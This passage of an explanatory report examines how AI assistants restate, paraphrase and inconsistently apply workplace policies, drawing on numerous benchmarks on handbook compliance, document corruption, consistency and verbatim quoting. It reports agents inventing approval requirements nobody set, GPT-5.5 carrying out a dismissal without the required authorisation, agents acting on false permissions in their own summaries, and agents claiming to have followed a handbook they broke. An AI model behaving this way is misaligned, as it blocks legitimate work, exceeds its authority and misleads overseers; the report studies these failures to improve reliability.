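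Experts wrote ten base handbooks, and the researchers then altered the rules for each task, changing, for example, who can authorise a dismissal or whether a medical test result stays valid for six months or twelve. An agent that relies on a remembered or assumed policy therefore fails wherever the altered handbook differs from it. Software checks the outcome of each task against an average of about 13 criteria, and the whole attempt fails if any one of them is not met.

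In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations passed 36.2% of attempts, and most of the leading ones passed fewer than 25%. Top scores had risen by November, when the leaderboard in *DAYJOB*, from benchmark maker Surge AI, showed Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 47.7% and Gemini 4 Argon at 36.6%.

An agent can apply a dozen rules correctly and still fail a task by missing one more, so these scores don't mean that models misstate half of all rules. In an earlier round, allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the leading scores. The agents were also carrying out tasks, not explaining policy to staff.

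The scores also don't show how often a remembered rule caused the failure. In one HR task, the handbook allowed staff to start a dismissal only with written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss someone immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined, and in one of them it searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead. It may have assumed that a senior manager's order is enough, as it might be in other workplaces. Panavas and colleagues instead explain the failure as the model obeying the latest message, which may also be right.

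To separate these explanations, the benchmark would need matching tasks in which the handbook contains the usual rule. An employer could easily run that comparison on its own assistant by asking the same questions about two copies of the leave policy, one with the usual 12 weeks and one with 16, and counting the wrong figures in each set of answers. If errors were more common with the 16-week copy, the model's expectations would be the likely cause.

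### Restating a restatement

Few employees ask a question that leads straight back to the original policy. HR may summarise the policy for the intranet, someone may turn the summary into a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), and the assistant may find the FAQ first because it is worded like a question. The leave rule could change along the way like this:

| Stage | Wording | What has changed |
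|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Staff with a year's service can take up to 16 weeks' parental leave, the first 10 at full pay, with 28 days' written notice." | The exclusion of agency workers, HR's power to waive notice, and the word "continuous" have gone |
| FAQ | "How much parental leave can I take? Up to 16 weeks after a year with us. Please give a month's notice in writing." | The pay has gone, and 28 days has become a month |
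| Chat answer | "You can take up to 16 weeks once you've been with us a year. Try to let your manager know about a month ahead." | Written notice has become a friendly suggestion |

An agency worker could think the chat answer means yes. A faithfulness check against the FAQ would reveal only the softened notice requirement, because the FAQ also omits the exclusion.

Errors in a chain are also hard to reverse. If each version follows logically from the one before, the last still follows from the first, so the chain loses detail without becoming false. But once one version overstates what the rule promises, every faithful restatement of that version repeats the error. A model given only the FAQ can't recover the missing exclusion. It can only guess from what such rules usually contain, so its expectations may again replace the actual rule.

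### Losses over twenty edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors build up when a model repeatedly edits the same document. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, from accounting to music notation. Each edit comes with a second instruction that reverses it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original. Ten such round trips make 20 interactions.

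The scores reflect changes in meaning more than changes in wording. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Across 19 models, an average of 50% of a document's content was missing or wrong after 20 interactions. For the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, the average was 25%.

A small constant loss would be enough to produce that total. If each interaction removes a share x of what remains, then:

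> (1 − x)²⁰ = 0.75, so x = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.014

That is about 1.4% per interaction. At the same rate, the three rewrites from policy to chat answer would lose about 4%. The measured scores fell faster than this at first and more slowly later:

| Interactions | Content left at a constant loss of 1.4% | Average for the three best models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 81.8% |
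| 20 | 75.0% | 75.2% |

Even those averages are misleading for a single document. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the total loss came from round trips that each lost 10 points or more, while many others left the document almost intact. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of the runs included at least one such failure within 20 interactions.

If restated policies fail in the same way, most chains of rewrites will preserve the leave rule, but an occasional one will drop the whole sentence about agency workers. An HR team that checks ten answers could easily find nothing wrong. The errors may also be getting harder to spot, because weaker models mostly deleted content while the best ones mostly altered it, and a reader is less likely to spot a wrong notice period than a missing one.

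The benchmark is a demanding test of editing, and nobody restates a leave policy 20 times in a row. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026 after the paper attracted attention, calls it a stress test and adds that checking steps and specialised tools can reduce the losses in working systems. Models are also improving quickly. GPT 4o preserved 14.7% of the content, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. The pattern of rare, large errors is the finding most likely to apply to workplace rules, rather than the 25% figure.

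### Rules that appear in an agent's own notes

Rewriting can add rules as well as remove them. An agent on a long task eventually runs out of room for its history, so it writes a summary, discards most of the history and continues from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked whether such handoff summaries contained permissions or requirements that the record contradicted. The tasks were artificial, and each came with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do.

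In the main count on new tasks, the results for two small open models were:

| Model | Summaries | With an unsupported restriction | With an unsupported authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

Chu calls these figures lower bounds because a case counted only if a simple program flagged the summary as possibly containing an unsupported rule and two AI readers then agreed that it did. For restrictions, the program flagged 117 summaries and the readers confirmed 39. Nobody read the other 2,021 for restrictions, so the number of missed cases is unknown. If 1% of them contained an unsupported restriction, there would be about 20 more cases, and the overall rate would rise from 1.8% to 2.8%. The readers may also have been too strict, since two people who checked a sample found more unsupported rules than the AI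 readers did.

Many of the invented restrictions began with a real event. In one run, the system rejected an agent's request to publish release notes to a destination that didn't exist in the task. The summary for the next stage then included an instruction to "obtain explicit approval", although publishing to the correct destination needed none. Similarly, an HR assistant could record one refused request for August leave as a rule that August leave needs a director's approval.

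Other unsupported restrictions seem to have begun as guesses. In an earlier set of tasks, 46 of 64 unsupported restrictions followed reasoning in which the agent had linked the action with approval, often with no more than "I might need approval". The guess became a requirement once it was in the summary. A vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval," had encouraged this. Chu replaced it with one stating that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On new tasks, unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% of summaries to 0.3%, and requests for necessary approvals barely changed.

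Unsupported authorisations were rarer but could do more harm. One summary included a colleague's approval to rename a folder but omitted that he had since withdrawn it. The next stage renamed the folder in two of four runs, but in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text.

### Going back to the authoritative text

If errors build up with repeated rewriting, the natural remedy is to work from the authoritative text every time. If each restatement has a 5% chance of seriously changing a rule, then after three restatements, each based on the last, the chance of at least one serious change is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. An assistant that always works from the original policy keeps the risk at 5% for each restatement.

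Chu's experiments provide some direct evidence. The next stage took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs whose summaries contained a false authorisation, but in none when it received the full history instead. In a later set, the full history reduced such actions from 17 of 48 runs to four. It also reduced unnecessary caution, though less completely. In the main set of runs with an unsupported restriction, the next stage asked for confirmation in 121 of 156 with the summary and 55 of 156 with the full history.

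Adding the correct rule beside a wrong one worked much less well than removing the wrong one. In a separate test, Chu planted false approvals in the summaries, and the next stage acted on them in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions to the same summary reduced this only to 42 runs, but replacing the false sentence with neutral text reduced it to one. This suggests that employers can't fix the problem of an inaccurate FAQ just by loading the policy alongside it. They should remove the FAQ from the search index or have HR rewrite it from the policy whenever the policy changes.

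Giving the model the whole document isn't always best either. In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) after 20 interactions, but only 60% of documents ten times as long. For a leave question, the relevant rule with all its exceptions is probably a better source than a 100-page handbook.

Returning to the text also doesn't stop a model's expectations from changing a rule, because this can happen while the text is in front of the model. Agents that failed HANDBOOK.md tasks had often found the right handbook, quoted it and cited the sections they went on to break. Surge AI reports in its own account of the benchmark that almost every failed attempt ended with the agent saying it had followed the handbook. A citation or an assurance from the model is therefore weak evidence that its answer is faithful.

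Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important controls with ordinary software outside the model. A simple version for an HR assistant would be a program that compares every number in an answer with the numbers in the rule. It would catch "12 weeks" in place of "16 weeks", and it would catch "a month" in place of "28 days" if it also recognised periods written in words. It would miss a dropped exclusion for agency workers, because the exclusion contains no number.

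## Different answers to different employees

Employees can compare an assistant's answers with the answers their coworkers get, as well as with the policy. If two people in the same situation get different answers, at least one of them has a reason to complain, even before anyone checks the rule. An assistant is consistent if its statements of the rule lead to the same outcome for everyone whose relevant circumstances are the same, even if the wording differs.

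### Which differences are proper

The rule determines which circumstances are relevant. For the leave rule, they are length of service, type of contract, date of notice and whether the child arrived early. Answers may vary with these facts, but employees who share them should be told the same rule whatever else differs, such as their age, the day they ask, or the wording and language of the question.

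An agency worker and a direct employee should therefore get different answers, and so should staff in two countries with different policies. Two direct employees with three years' service should not, even if one of them misspells "parental" or mentions being 58. Some cases are harder to sort:

| Case | Is the difference proper? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A weak reader gets short sentences that keep every condition | Yes | The rule has not changed |
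| A weak reader gets a simple version without the exclusion of agency workers | Only if the assistant knows that this person is not an agency worker | Reading ability doesn't affect eligibility |
| The assistant mentions the 12-month condition only to the employee whose payroll record it can't see | Yes | Each answer is complete, given what the assistant knows |
| One parent hears that HR will probably waive the notice period, and another that it probably won't | No | HR decides, and both parents need to know that |
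| An employee in London asks in Chinese and gets an answer based on Chinese law | No | Language doesn't determine which country's rules apply |

Simplification is meant to help, but it is the most troublesome of these because the employees most likely to receive a shortened rule are also the least likely to read the full policy and notice what is missing.

General chatbots often assume a country when the question doesn't name one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese on matters such as labour protections, tax and pensions, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of replies to the English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to the Chinese prompts. The prompts were bare phrases such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage",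 and a real question would often contain more clues. An employer's own assistant can avoid guessing by taking the country from the employment record.

### Agreement and correctness

Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and there is only one plausible wrong answer. For two colleagues in the same position:

> both right: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
>
> both wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
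>
> one right and one wrong: 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Employees who ask a language model about the same workplace rule get conflicting answers 18% of the time. If ten colleagues ask, the chance that they don't all get the same answer is about 65%.

If the errors are systematic, the assistant always gets the same 10% of questions wrong. It might, for example, drop the service requirement whenever anyone asks about parental leave. Each answer still has a 90% chance of being right, so this assistant is no more accurate than the first. But the two colleagues never disagree, and they are both wrong 10% of the time instead of 1%. These errors are harder to find, because employees who compare answers will see no conflict.

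Most real systems probably fall between these extremes. The chance that two answers conflict is 0.18 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between one answer being right and the other being right. If ρ is 0.5, the chance is 9%.

An accuracy of 0.9 is realistic for simple questions. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) includes an audit of 1,000 real exchanges with one company's chatbot. The error rate was 9.4% when a single policy applied and 29.0% when several did. At a 29% error rate, two colleagues who asked the same question would get conflicting answers about 41% of the time if errors were independent.

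Language models also make systematic errors. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of 68 cases wrong under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers repeated each of those seven cases ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong. Every error rejected an eligible applicant. A prompt designed to fix this reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals. The researchers' company sells a rule engine that competes with language models, and they built the test around a known weakness, so the error rate is weak evidence about ordinary leave questions. However, the 70 repeats show that asking again is not a reliable check.

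### Chance and model updates

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two employees who type exactly the same question can get different answers. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most probable word, which in theory removes the variation.

In practice, some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models which of two parties should win in each of 500 legal disputes. They put each dispute to each model 20 times, with identical text and a temperature of zero. Claude 3.5 picked each party at least once in 10.6% of the disputes, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. The companies don't publish enough detail to explain this. Different servers may round numbers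 slightly differently, which could tip a close choice between two words and change the rest of the answer.

These figures are higher than the rate at which two colleagues would get conflicting answers. A dispute with 19 answers for one party and one for the other counts as unstable, but only about one pair of answers in ten would conflict. The disputes were also unusually hard, since each came from a US appeal court whose three judges had split. A legal expert who read pairs of opposing answers found none of the analysis unsound; the model had weighed the arguments differently. A rule that requires "reasonable notice" could produce the same instability, while one that requires "28 days" gives a model much less to weigh.

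An employer that runs its own model may be able to eliminate this source of variation. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) repeated financial tasks under fixed settings and found that two small models gave identical output every time at a temperature of zero. At 0.2, still a low setting, RAG answers were only 25–75% consistent.

Employees who ask on different days may also be using different models without knowing it. Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's score on Simpson and colleagues' insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100%, and Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on the spacecraft cases fell from 10% to 1.5%, although neither model's name had changed. But an employee who got a wrong answer in March would have had no reason to ask again. An employer can limit the problem by repeating the same test questions every week and keeping a record of past answers, so that it can contact anyone who received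 a wrong one.

### Wording and search

A differently worded question can change the passages that the search finds, what the model writes from them, or both. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates the two effects. The researchers took questions from six general-knowledge collections and used a model to write five equivalent versions of each. They then measured three things, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers:

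| What they compared | Range across the six collections |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the passages found for two versions | 27–52% |
| Agreement between answers when each version had its own search | 48–78% |
| Agreement between answers when every version used the same passages | 68–89% |

The overlap between two searches is the number of passages they share, divided by the number of distinct passages they find in total. If each search returns five passages and three are the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 43%.

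Using the same passages each time removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement, depending on the collection. The rest came from how the model wrote its answers, since the temperature was zero. Better search would solve only part of the problem. Search could cause more disagreement in a company whose files resemble SAP's, because a small change in a question's wording might retrieve the near-copy for another region.

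Average accuracy barely changed between the original questions and the reworded ones. An employer that tests each question in one wording could therefore measure accuracy correctly and still miss the inconsistency. Two answers can also differ without either being false, because each can leave out part of the rule. One employee might learn only about the 10 weeks at full pay and another only about the 28 days' notice.

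The researchers then trained the model to give similar answers to equivalent questions. Agreement rose on all six collections, from 78% to 91% on one of them. On another, agreement rose from 53% to 59% while the share of answers judged correct fell from 61% to 59%. The drop is small enough to be noise, but it illustrates why an employer shouldn't treat agreement as accuracy.

Some assistants decide whether to search before answering. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, found that human rewordings of a question reversed this decision in up to 55% of cases. Spelling errors cut one system's accuracy on a set of multi-step questions from 63.4% to 50.6%. Software added these errors, and they were severe ("child of the director" became "childer ar the directer"), so most employees' typing would do less damage. Larger models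 were more accurate but not more robust to variations in the question. When a workplace assistant skips the search, it answers from general knowledge instead of the employer's policy. An employee who asks about "parental leave entitlement" might get the policy's 16 weeks, while a colleague who asks how long they can be off with the baby gets the more familiar 12. Requiring a search for every policy question would prevent this.

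### Conversation history and personal details

A chatbot usually sends the model the earlier part of a conversation along with the latest question, so the same question can reach the model with different histories. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same factual questions to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. They then compared the answers by the user's gender, ethnicity and other characteristics.

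One set of questions gave all the facts relevant to a US government benefit and asked whether the user was eligible. Both models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were less likely to say yes to women and non-binary people than to men, although gender had no bearing on eligibility. On another set about legal rights, including whether an employee can refuse to let an employer track their location by phone, Llama 3 was more likely to give a favourable answer to women and non-binary people than to men. Because the disadvantaged group changes with the subject, an employer can't correct for the bias with a simple adjustment.

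Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of "yes", so many of the differences may have been too small to change the answer a user would see. Some users may also have stated their gender or age, so the model didn't have to infer it from their style. An HR assistant could avoid most of these differences by sending the model only the current question and the employment facts that the rule depends on. It would still need some of the conversation history to answer a follow-up such as "What if the baby comes early?"

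Other systems include personal details to tailor their answers. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, mostly US public policy. It repeated each request for 100 invented users whose age, sex, education, occupation and other details came from a dataset based on the US population. Software then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.8555, and model scores ranged from 0.6719 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.9137 for Grok-4.

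Those scores reflect both the user's details and chance, so the researchers also had each model answer one question 100 times for a single invented user. For 20 of the 25 models, answers varied more between users than they did for that one user. When the researchers compared just the names of organisations and other entities in the answers, this was true of only 14 models. This suggests that personal details changed the emphasis of answers more than the facts in them, although the repeated test covered only one topic and one user.

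A high score would be weak evidence that employees were told the same leave policy. The measure compares general meaning, so "You can take 12 weeks" and "You can take 16 weeks" would probably count as very similar. The requests were also more open-ended than a question about notice, which has one right answer. Two different lists of five true facts about housing costs can both be acceptable.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers about border security, with analogies such as showing a library card. This result does resemble the hard case of the weak reader. A similar answer about leave would help a 19-year-old apprentice if it kept the service requirement but harm them if it didn't. An employer has little reason to send the model an employee's age unless the rule depends on it.

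### Dialect and language

Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, tested whether models answer less well when people write in a dialect. The models had to decide which sentences in a mobile app's privacy policy answered a question. Software rewrote the questions in many English dialects, and the researchers highlighted the five with the lowest average scores. They also tested a remedy in which one agent translates the question into standard American English, a second answers it, and the first checks whether the answer fits the original question. The table gives F1 scores for prompts without worked examples.

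| Model | Standard American English | Lowest of the five dialects | Standard, with translation | Lowest, with translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.394 | 0.301 (Southwest England) | 0.601 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.469 | 0.325 (Aboriginal English) | 0.549 | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 0.532 | 0.510 (rural African American English) | 0.582 | 0.566 |

The drop in scores for dialects varied widely between models, and DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher on Jamaican English than on standard American English. The gaps are probably larger than most dialect speakers would experience, because the five dialects were the ones with the lowest scores and a program wrote the questions.

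General improvements to the prompt mattered more than dialect for GPT-4o-mini. Adding worked examples, without any translation, raised its score on Southwest England dialect from 0.301 to 0.547, well above its original score on standard English. But a gap of 0.058 remained, so raising everyone's accuracy didn't make the service equal. When the checking step changed the first answer, it corrected a mistake in 63% of cases but introduced one in 24%.

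Differences between languages can be larger. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 426 health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese, at a temperature of zero. GPT-4o divided each answer into parts and compared each part with its English equivalent. The main answers were inconsistent in about 15–38% of cases, depending on the model and language, and the parts about individual circumstances and caveats were inconsistent in 60–86%.

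That contrast matters for workplace rules because a policy's caveats are its conditions and exceptions. A caveat missing in one language counted as an inconsistency, and the Turkish answers often lacked one. An employee who asked in English could therefore learn that parental leave is 16 weeks and has a service requirement, while one who asked in Turkish learned only that it is 16 weeks.

The models in the health study worked from general knowledge, so an assistant that finds the same policy for every employee should do better. Schlicht and colleagues didn't measure which answers were correct, and for German, GPT-4o's judgements agreed only moderately with a human reader's. No one appears to have run an equivalent test on an employer's documents. An employer with a multilingual workforce could run one by asking the assistant the same ten questions in each language and checking every answer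 for the same list of conditions.

### When the employer's documents disagree

Even a faithful assistant can give two answers if the documents contain two rules. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a contradiction as a pair of clauses that both apply in some situation where no single course of action satisfies both. By this definition, a stricter leave policy for temporary staff doesn't contradict the policy for permanent staff, because no employee is subject to both. The definition separates proper from improper variation in the documents, much as c and x do in the answers.

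Finding contradictions by hand is slow. The 1,755 clauses in one local government's HR policies form more than 1.5 million pairs. The researchers' software first searches for clauses on the same subject, then has a model pick out pairs that might conflict. Another model reads each pair together with the five clauses on either side, which often contain an exception that resolves the apparent conflict. On the local government's policies, this context reduced GPT-5.1's false alarms from 29 to 5.

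The software found five real contradictions, three in the University of South Florida's HR rules and two in the US Defense Department's policies for civilian staff:

- The university requires staff to report discrimination on one form under one policy and on a different form under another.
- One university regulation denies employees without permanent status the right to file a grievance about being dismissed, while another lets them file one if the university has misapplied a regulation.
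- The university requires employees to be in pay status to receive any pay increase, but guarantees those returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases they missed.
- Two Defense Department volumes set different performance standards for a bonus.
- One volume places people on a re-employment list ahead of military spouses in hiring, while another requires managers to select a spouse who is among the best qualified.

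Because the grievance rules contradict each other, the answer an employee gets can depend on how they word the question. Suppose two temporary employees lose their jobs because a manager misapplied a regulation. One asks, "Can I file a grievance about my dismissal?" The search finds the first regulation, and the assistant answers no. The other asks, "Can I file a grievance if a regulation was misapplied?" This time the search finds the second regulation, and the assistant answers yes. Each answer is faithful to its passage, so checking it against that passage would find no error.

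Giving the model both passages may not be enough, because earlier research cited by Sami and colleagues found that models confidently pick one side of a conflict instead of pointing it out. The assistant's prompt should include an instruction to report any conflict and refer the employee to HR, but the lasting fix is for HR to correct the documents.

Five contradictions is a small number for two large sets of rules, and none were confirmed in the local government's policies. The true count may be higher, because when researchers planted contradictions in the local government's policies as a test, the software found only 55–59% of those between separate documents. A person reading one policy at a time is also least likely to notice contradictions of this kind.

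### Whether HR staff are more consistent

HR officers surely contradict one another too, as defenders of these assistants can point out, but no one appears to have published a measurement of how often. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, argues that comparing a model's answers with lawyers' answers is of limited use because each lawyer may answer differently, but it gives no figures.

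In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's disputes, judges disagreed with one another more often than any tested model contradicted itself, though the comparison is rough. When three judges split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, or 67%. Gemini 1.5, the least stable model, contradicted itself in at most about 27% of pairs of answers. But the researchers chose the disputes because the judges had disagreed, and the comparison is between three different people and one model answering repeatedly. A fairer test would put ordinary leave questions to several HR officers, and to the same officer more than once. The law students who rated insurance simplifications and the pharmacists who checked hospital guides also disagreed often, though they were judging restatements, not writing them.

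HR officers also give inconsistent answers, which weakens the case for demanding perfect consistency from an assistant, but the two kinds of inconsistency differ. An HR officer who gives a doubtful answer can remember giving it, ask a colleague and call the employee back, while an assistant can give the same wrong answer to hundreds of people before anyone complains. An assistant is also much easier to test than an HR team, because an employer can ask it one question in 50 wordings overnight.

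Everyone who opens the written policy reads the same words. An assistant that quoted the policy word for word would come closer to that consistency than one that paraphrased it, though its search could still find different passages for different employees.

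## Answering in the document's own words

A language model normally writes a quotation one word at a time, like everything else it writes, so the words inside the quotation marks may not match the policy. To guarantee exact wording, ordinary software has to copy the text from the policy or restrict which words the model can produce.

The table compares four ways to produce a verbatim answer, or a quotation inside a longer one.

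| Mechanism | What the model does | What it guarantees | Where it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning stored passages | Outputs a passage's identifier, which software looks up | The passage matches the stored text | The model picks the wrong passage, or too few |
| Marking spans | Labels the relevant words, which software copies | The copied words match the stored text | The labels miss a condition or cut into a sentence |
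| Constrained decoding | Writes an answer while software blocks any quoted word that departs from the source | Each quotation occurs in a retrieved passage | The constraint doesn't switch on, or the quotation stops too early |
| Prompting or training | Writes the quotation freely | Nothing, unless software checks it afterwards | The model changes, joins or shortens the text |

Even the guarantees cover only the stored text, so all four mechanisms can still quote an outdated policy, or the wrong one, perfectly.

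### Returning stored passages

Software first gives every passage an identifier. The model receives the question and the labelled passages, and outputs the identifiers of the passages that answer the question. Software then looks up each identifier and displays the stored text. The aircraft maintenance tool described earlier shows staff only this text, but most systems also have the model write an answer and attach the passages to it.

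OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, uses an employee handbook as an example. The handbook's first line allows remote work up to three days a week, its second requires a manager's approval for more, and its third allows exceptions for approved accommodations. If the model cites only the first line, an employee with an approved accommodation sees the handbook's exact words and still gets the wrong limit. The guide recommends citing whole blocks of text in most systems, partly because line numbers are harder for models to cite. Blocks also let HR keep a workplace rule and its exceptions together.

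A model can also output an identifier that doesn't exist. The guide's sample prompt forbids this, but its sample code checks only the identifier's format, so developers should also compare it with the list of real passages. A real identifier for the wrong passage is harder to catch. Invented identifiers seem rare, accounting for at most 2% of any model's citations in *VetScore* (2026), which tested six models on veterinary questions.

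### What the AI companies promise

The programmer Simon Willison describes an early version of this approach, which Matt Yeung called "Deterministic Quoting". Software copies quotations from the source documents, so the model cannot alter them. Willison says such systems are tricky to build and that a feature from Anthropic now handles the difficult parts.

Anthropic's citations feature splits documents into sentences and has the model output citations in a standard format. Software then converts these citations into the exact source text. An earlier version of *Citations*, the feature's documentation, states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A valid pointer leads to real text, but that text may not support the answer.

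The answer itself also remains in the model's own words. An assistant could write "You can take 16 weeks" and attach the full first sentence of the leave rule, but the employee would see the service requirement only by reading the attached text. According to Anthropic's current documentation, when a developer extracts a list of values from a document, the API (the interface through which developers use the model) doesn't guarantee a citation for each one. The model also can't cite scanned documents without readable text, which could exclude an old signed benefit plan.

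Developers can divide a document into blocks themselves instead of letting the software split it into sentences. The software doesn't split these blocks further, so an HR team could make the whole leave rule one block, and any citation of it would include the part about agency workers.

At launch, Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most systems developers had built themselves. One customer, the financial software company Endex, said invented sources and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to zero. Neither figure measures how often the cited text included every condition of a rule.

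Other companies promise less for their search tools. OpenAI's *File search* adds references to files, but returns the retrieved passages only if the developer requests them. Google's *File search* attaches the file's name, a source field and sometimes a page number. With only a file name, an employee can find the right policy but still has to search it for the sentence that contains the rule.

### Marking the relevant words

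VerbatimRAG, an open-source framework, keeps the usual search but replaces the writing step with marking and copying. In a version built for research papers, the process has five steps:

1. Software joins the question to a retrieved passage.
2. A small model gives each token in the passage a probability of being relevant.
3. Software keeps the tokens that reach a threshold of 0.2 and joins neighbouring ones into spans.
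4. It drops spans shorter than 10 characters and merges spans that are no more than 20 characters apart.
5. It copies the spans from the passage.

This model never writes text, so it can't change 28 days to 21. But the last step has to copy the original characters. In tests of another model that marks spans, about 0.6% of the extracts didn't match the source because software had rebuilt them from tokens, which changed some spacing and punctuation.

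Suppose that the leave rule follows an opening sentence, "We want new parents to feel supported", and that the employee with 11 months' service asks how much parental leave they can take. A good selection contains the whole rule and leaves out the opening:

> An employee with 12 months' continuous service may take up to 16 weeks' parental leave, the first 10 at full pay, if written notice is given at least 28 days before. Agency workers are not eligible. HR may waive the notice period if the child arrives early.

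A bad selection contains only the words closest to the question:

> may take up to 16 weeks' parental leave, the first 10 at full pay

The bad selection quotes the document exactly but leaves out the service requirement, so it misleads the employee in the same way as the assistant's paraphrase did.

Researchers usually score selections by counting words. Word-level precision is the share of copied words that human annotators marked as relevant, and word-level recall is the share of marked words that the system copied. F1 combines the two:

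> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an annotator marks all 47 words of the leave rule, four possible selections score as follows:

| Selection | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole rule | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| The whole rule and the opening sentence | 87% | 100% | 0.93 |
| The rule without the sentence about agency workers | 100% | 89% | 0.94 |
| Only the 14 words about weeks and pay | 100% | 30% | 0.46 |

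A selection that leaves out the agency workers gets a slightly better F1 score than one that adds a harmless sentence, because F1 weights every word equally. An employer should therefore check separately that the selection includes each condition and exception.

A span that starts too late can also change a rule's meaning. If the model misses the first two words of the safety rule, the software copies "open the guard until the supply has been isolated, locked off and tested dead", which omits the prohibition. Extending every span to cover its whole sentence would prevent this, but it wouldn't include a separate sentence about agency workers.

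### How much the best span-marker missed

In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) measured how well models mark spans in computational linguistics papers. They indexed more than 114,000 papers, used a language model to generate search queries, and retrieved five passages for each query. For the test, they annotated the passages for 20 queries themselves, 100 query-passage pairs in all. They judged 47 passages relevant and marked 78 spans in them, while for the other 53 the right response was to copy nothing.

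| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5, the best of the general language models | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small, with a prompt to select more text | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

The small model had the best F1 score, but it missed more than half of the words the annotators marked. About a third of the words it copied were unmarked. It copied only 28 of the 78 marked spans in full. It returned nothing for 60 passages, but only 53 were irrelevant, so it gave no answer for at least seven relevant ones.

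For workplace rules, the system with the highest F1 may not be the best choice. An unnecessary sentence takes a few seconds to read, but an employee who isn't told about an exception can lose their leave. Mistral Small's higher recall might therefore suit an HR assistant better, even though about two-thirds of what it copied was unnecessary and it still missed about a quarter of the marked words.

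These scores may not carry over to HR documents. Research papers are hard to excerpt, and the right amount of text varied widely. For one query, the annotators marked 92 characters of a 4,700-character passage in one paper and 1,447 of 1,902 characters in another. Recski and colleagues acknowledge that the test was small and that they could measure agreement between annotators only to a limited extent. HR staff might agree more easily on which sentences belong to a leave rule. The small model was trained on labels from a larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, and outscored it. An employer might therefore be able to train a small model on its own policies without labelling thousands of passages by hand.

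### Blocking words that are not in the source

Constrained decoding lets a model write an ordinary answer but controls what it can put inside a quotation. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed a version intended for aircraft maintenance. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. From then on, software finds every token that could continue the quotation in one of the retrieved passages and gives all other tokens a probability of zero, except for the closing bracket, which ends the quotation.

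For example, if the model has opened a bracket and written "up to", it can only write "16", the next word in the leave rule, or close the bracket. It can't write "12", however likely its training made that figure.

The researchers measured the share of quotations that occur as a continuous piece of text in at least one retrieved passage. They compared their method with SEMQA, in which the model writes bracketed quotations without any constraint, and NEST, which copies retrieved text mainly to save time. These are averages over four sets of questions:

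| Model | Constrained decoding | SEMQA | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
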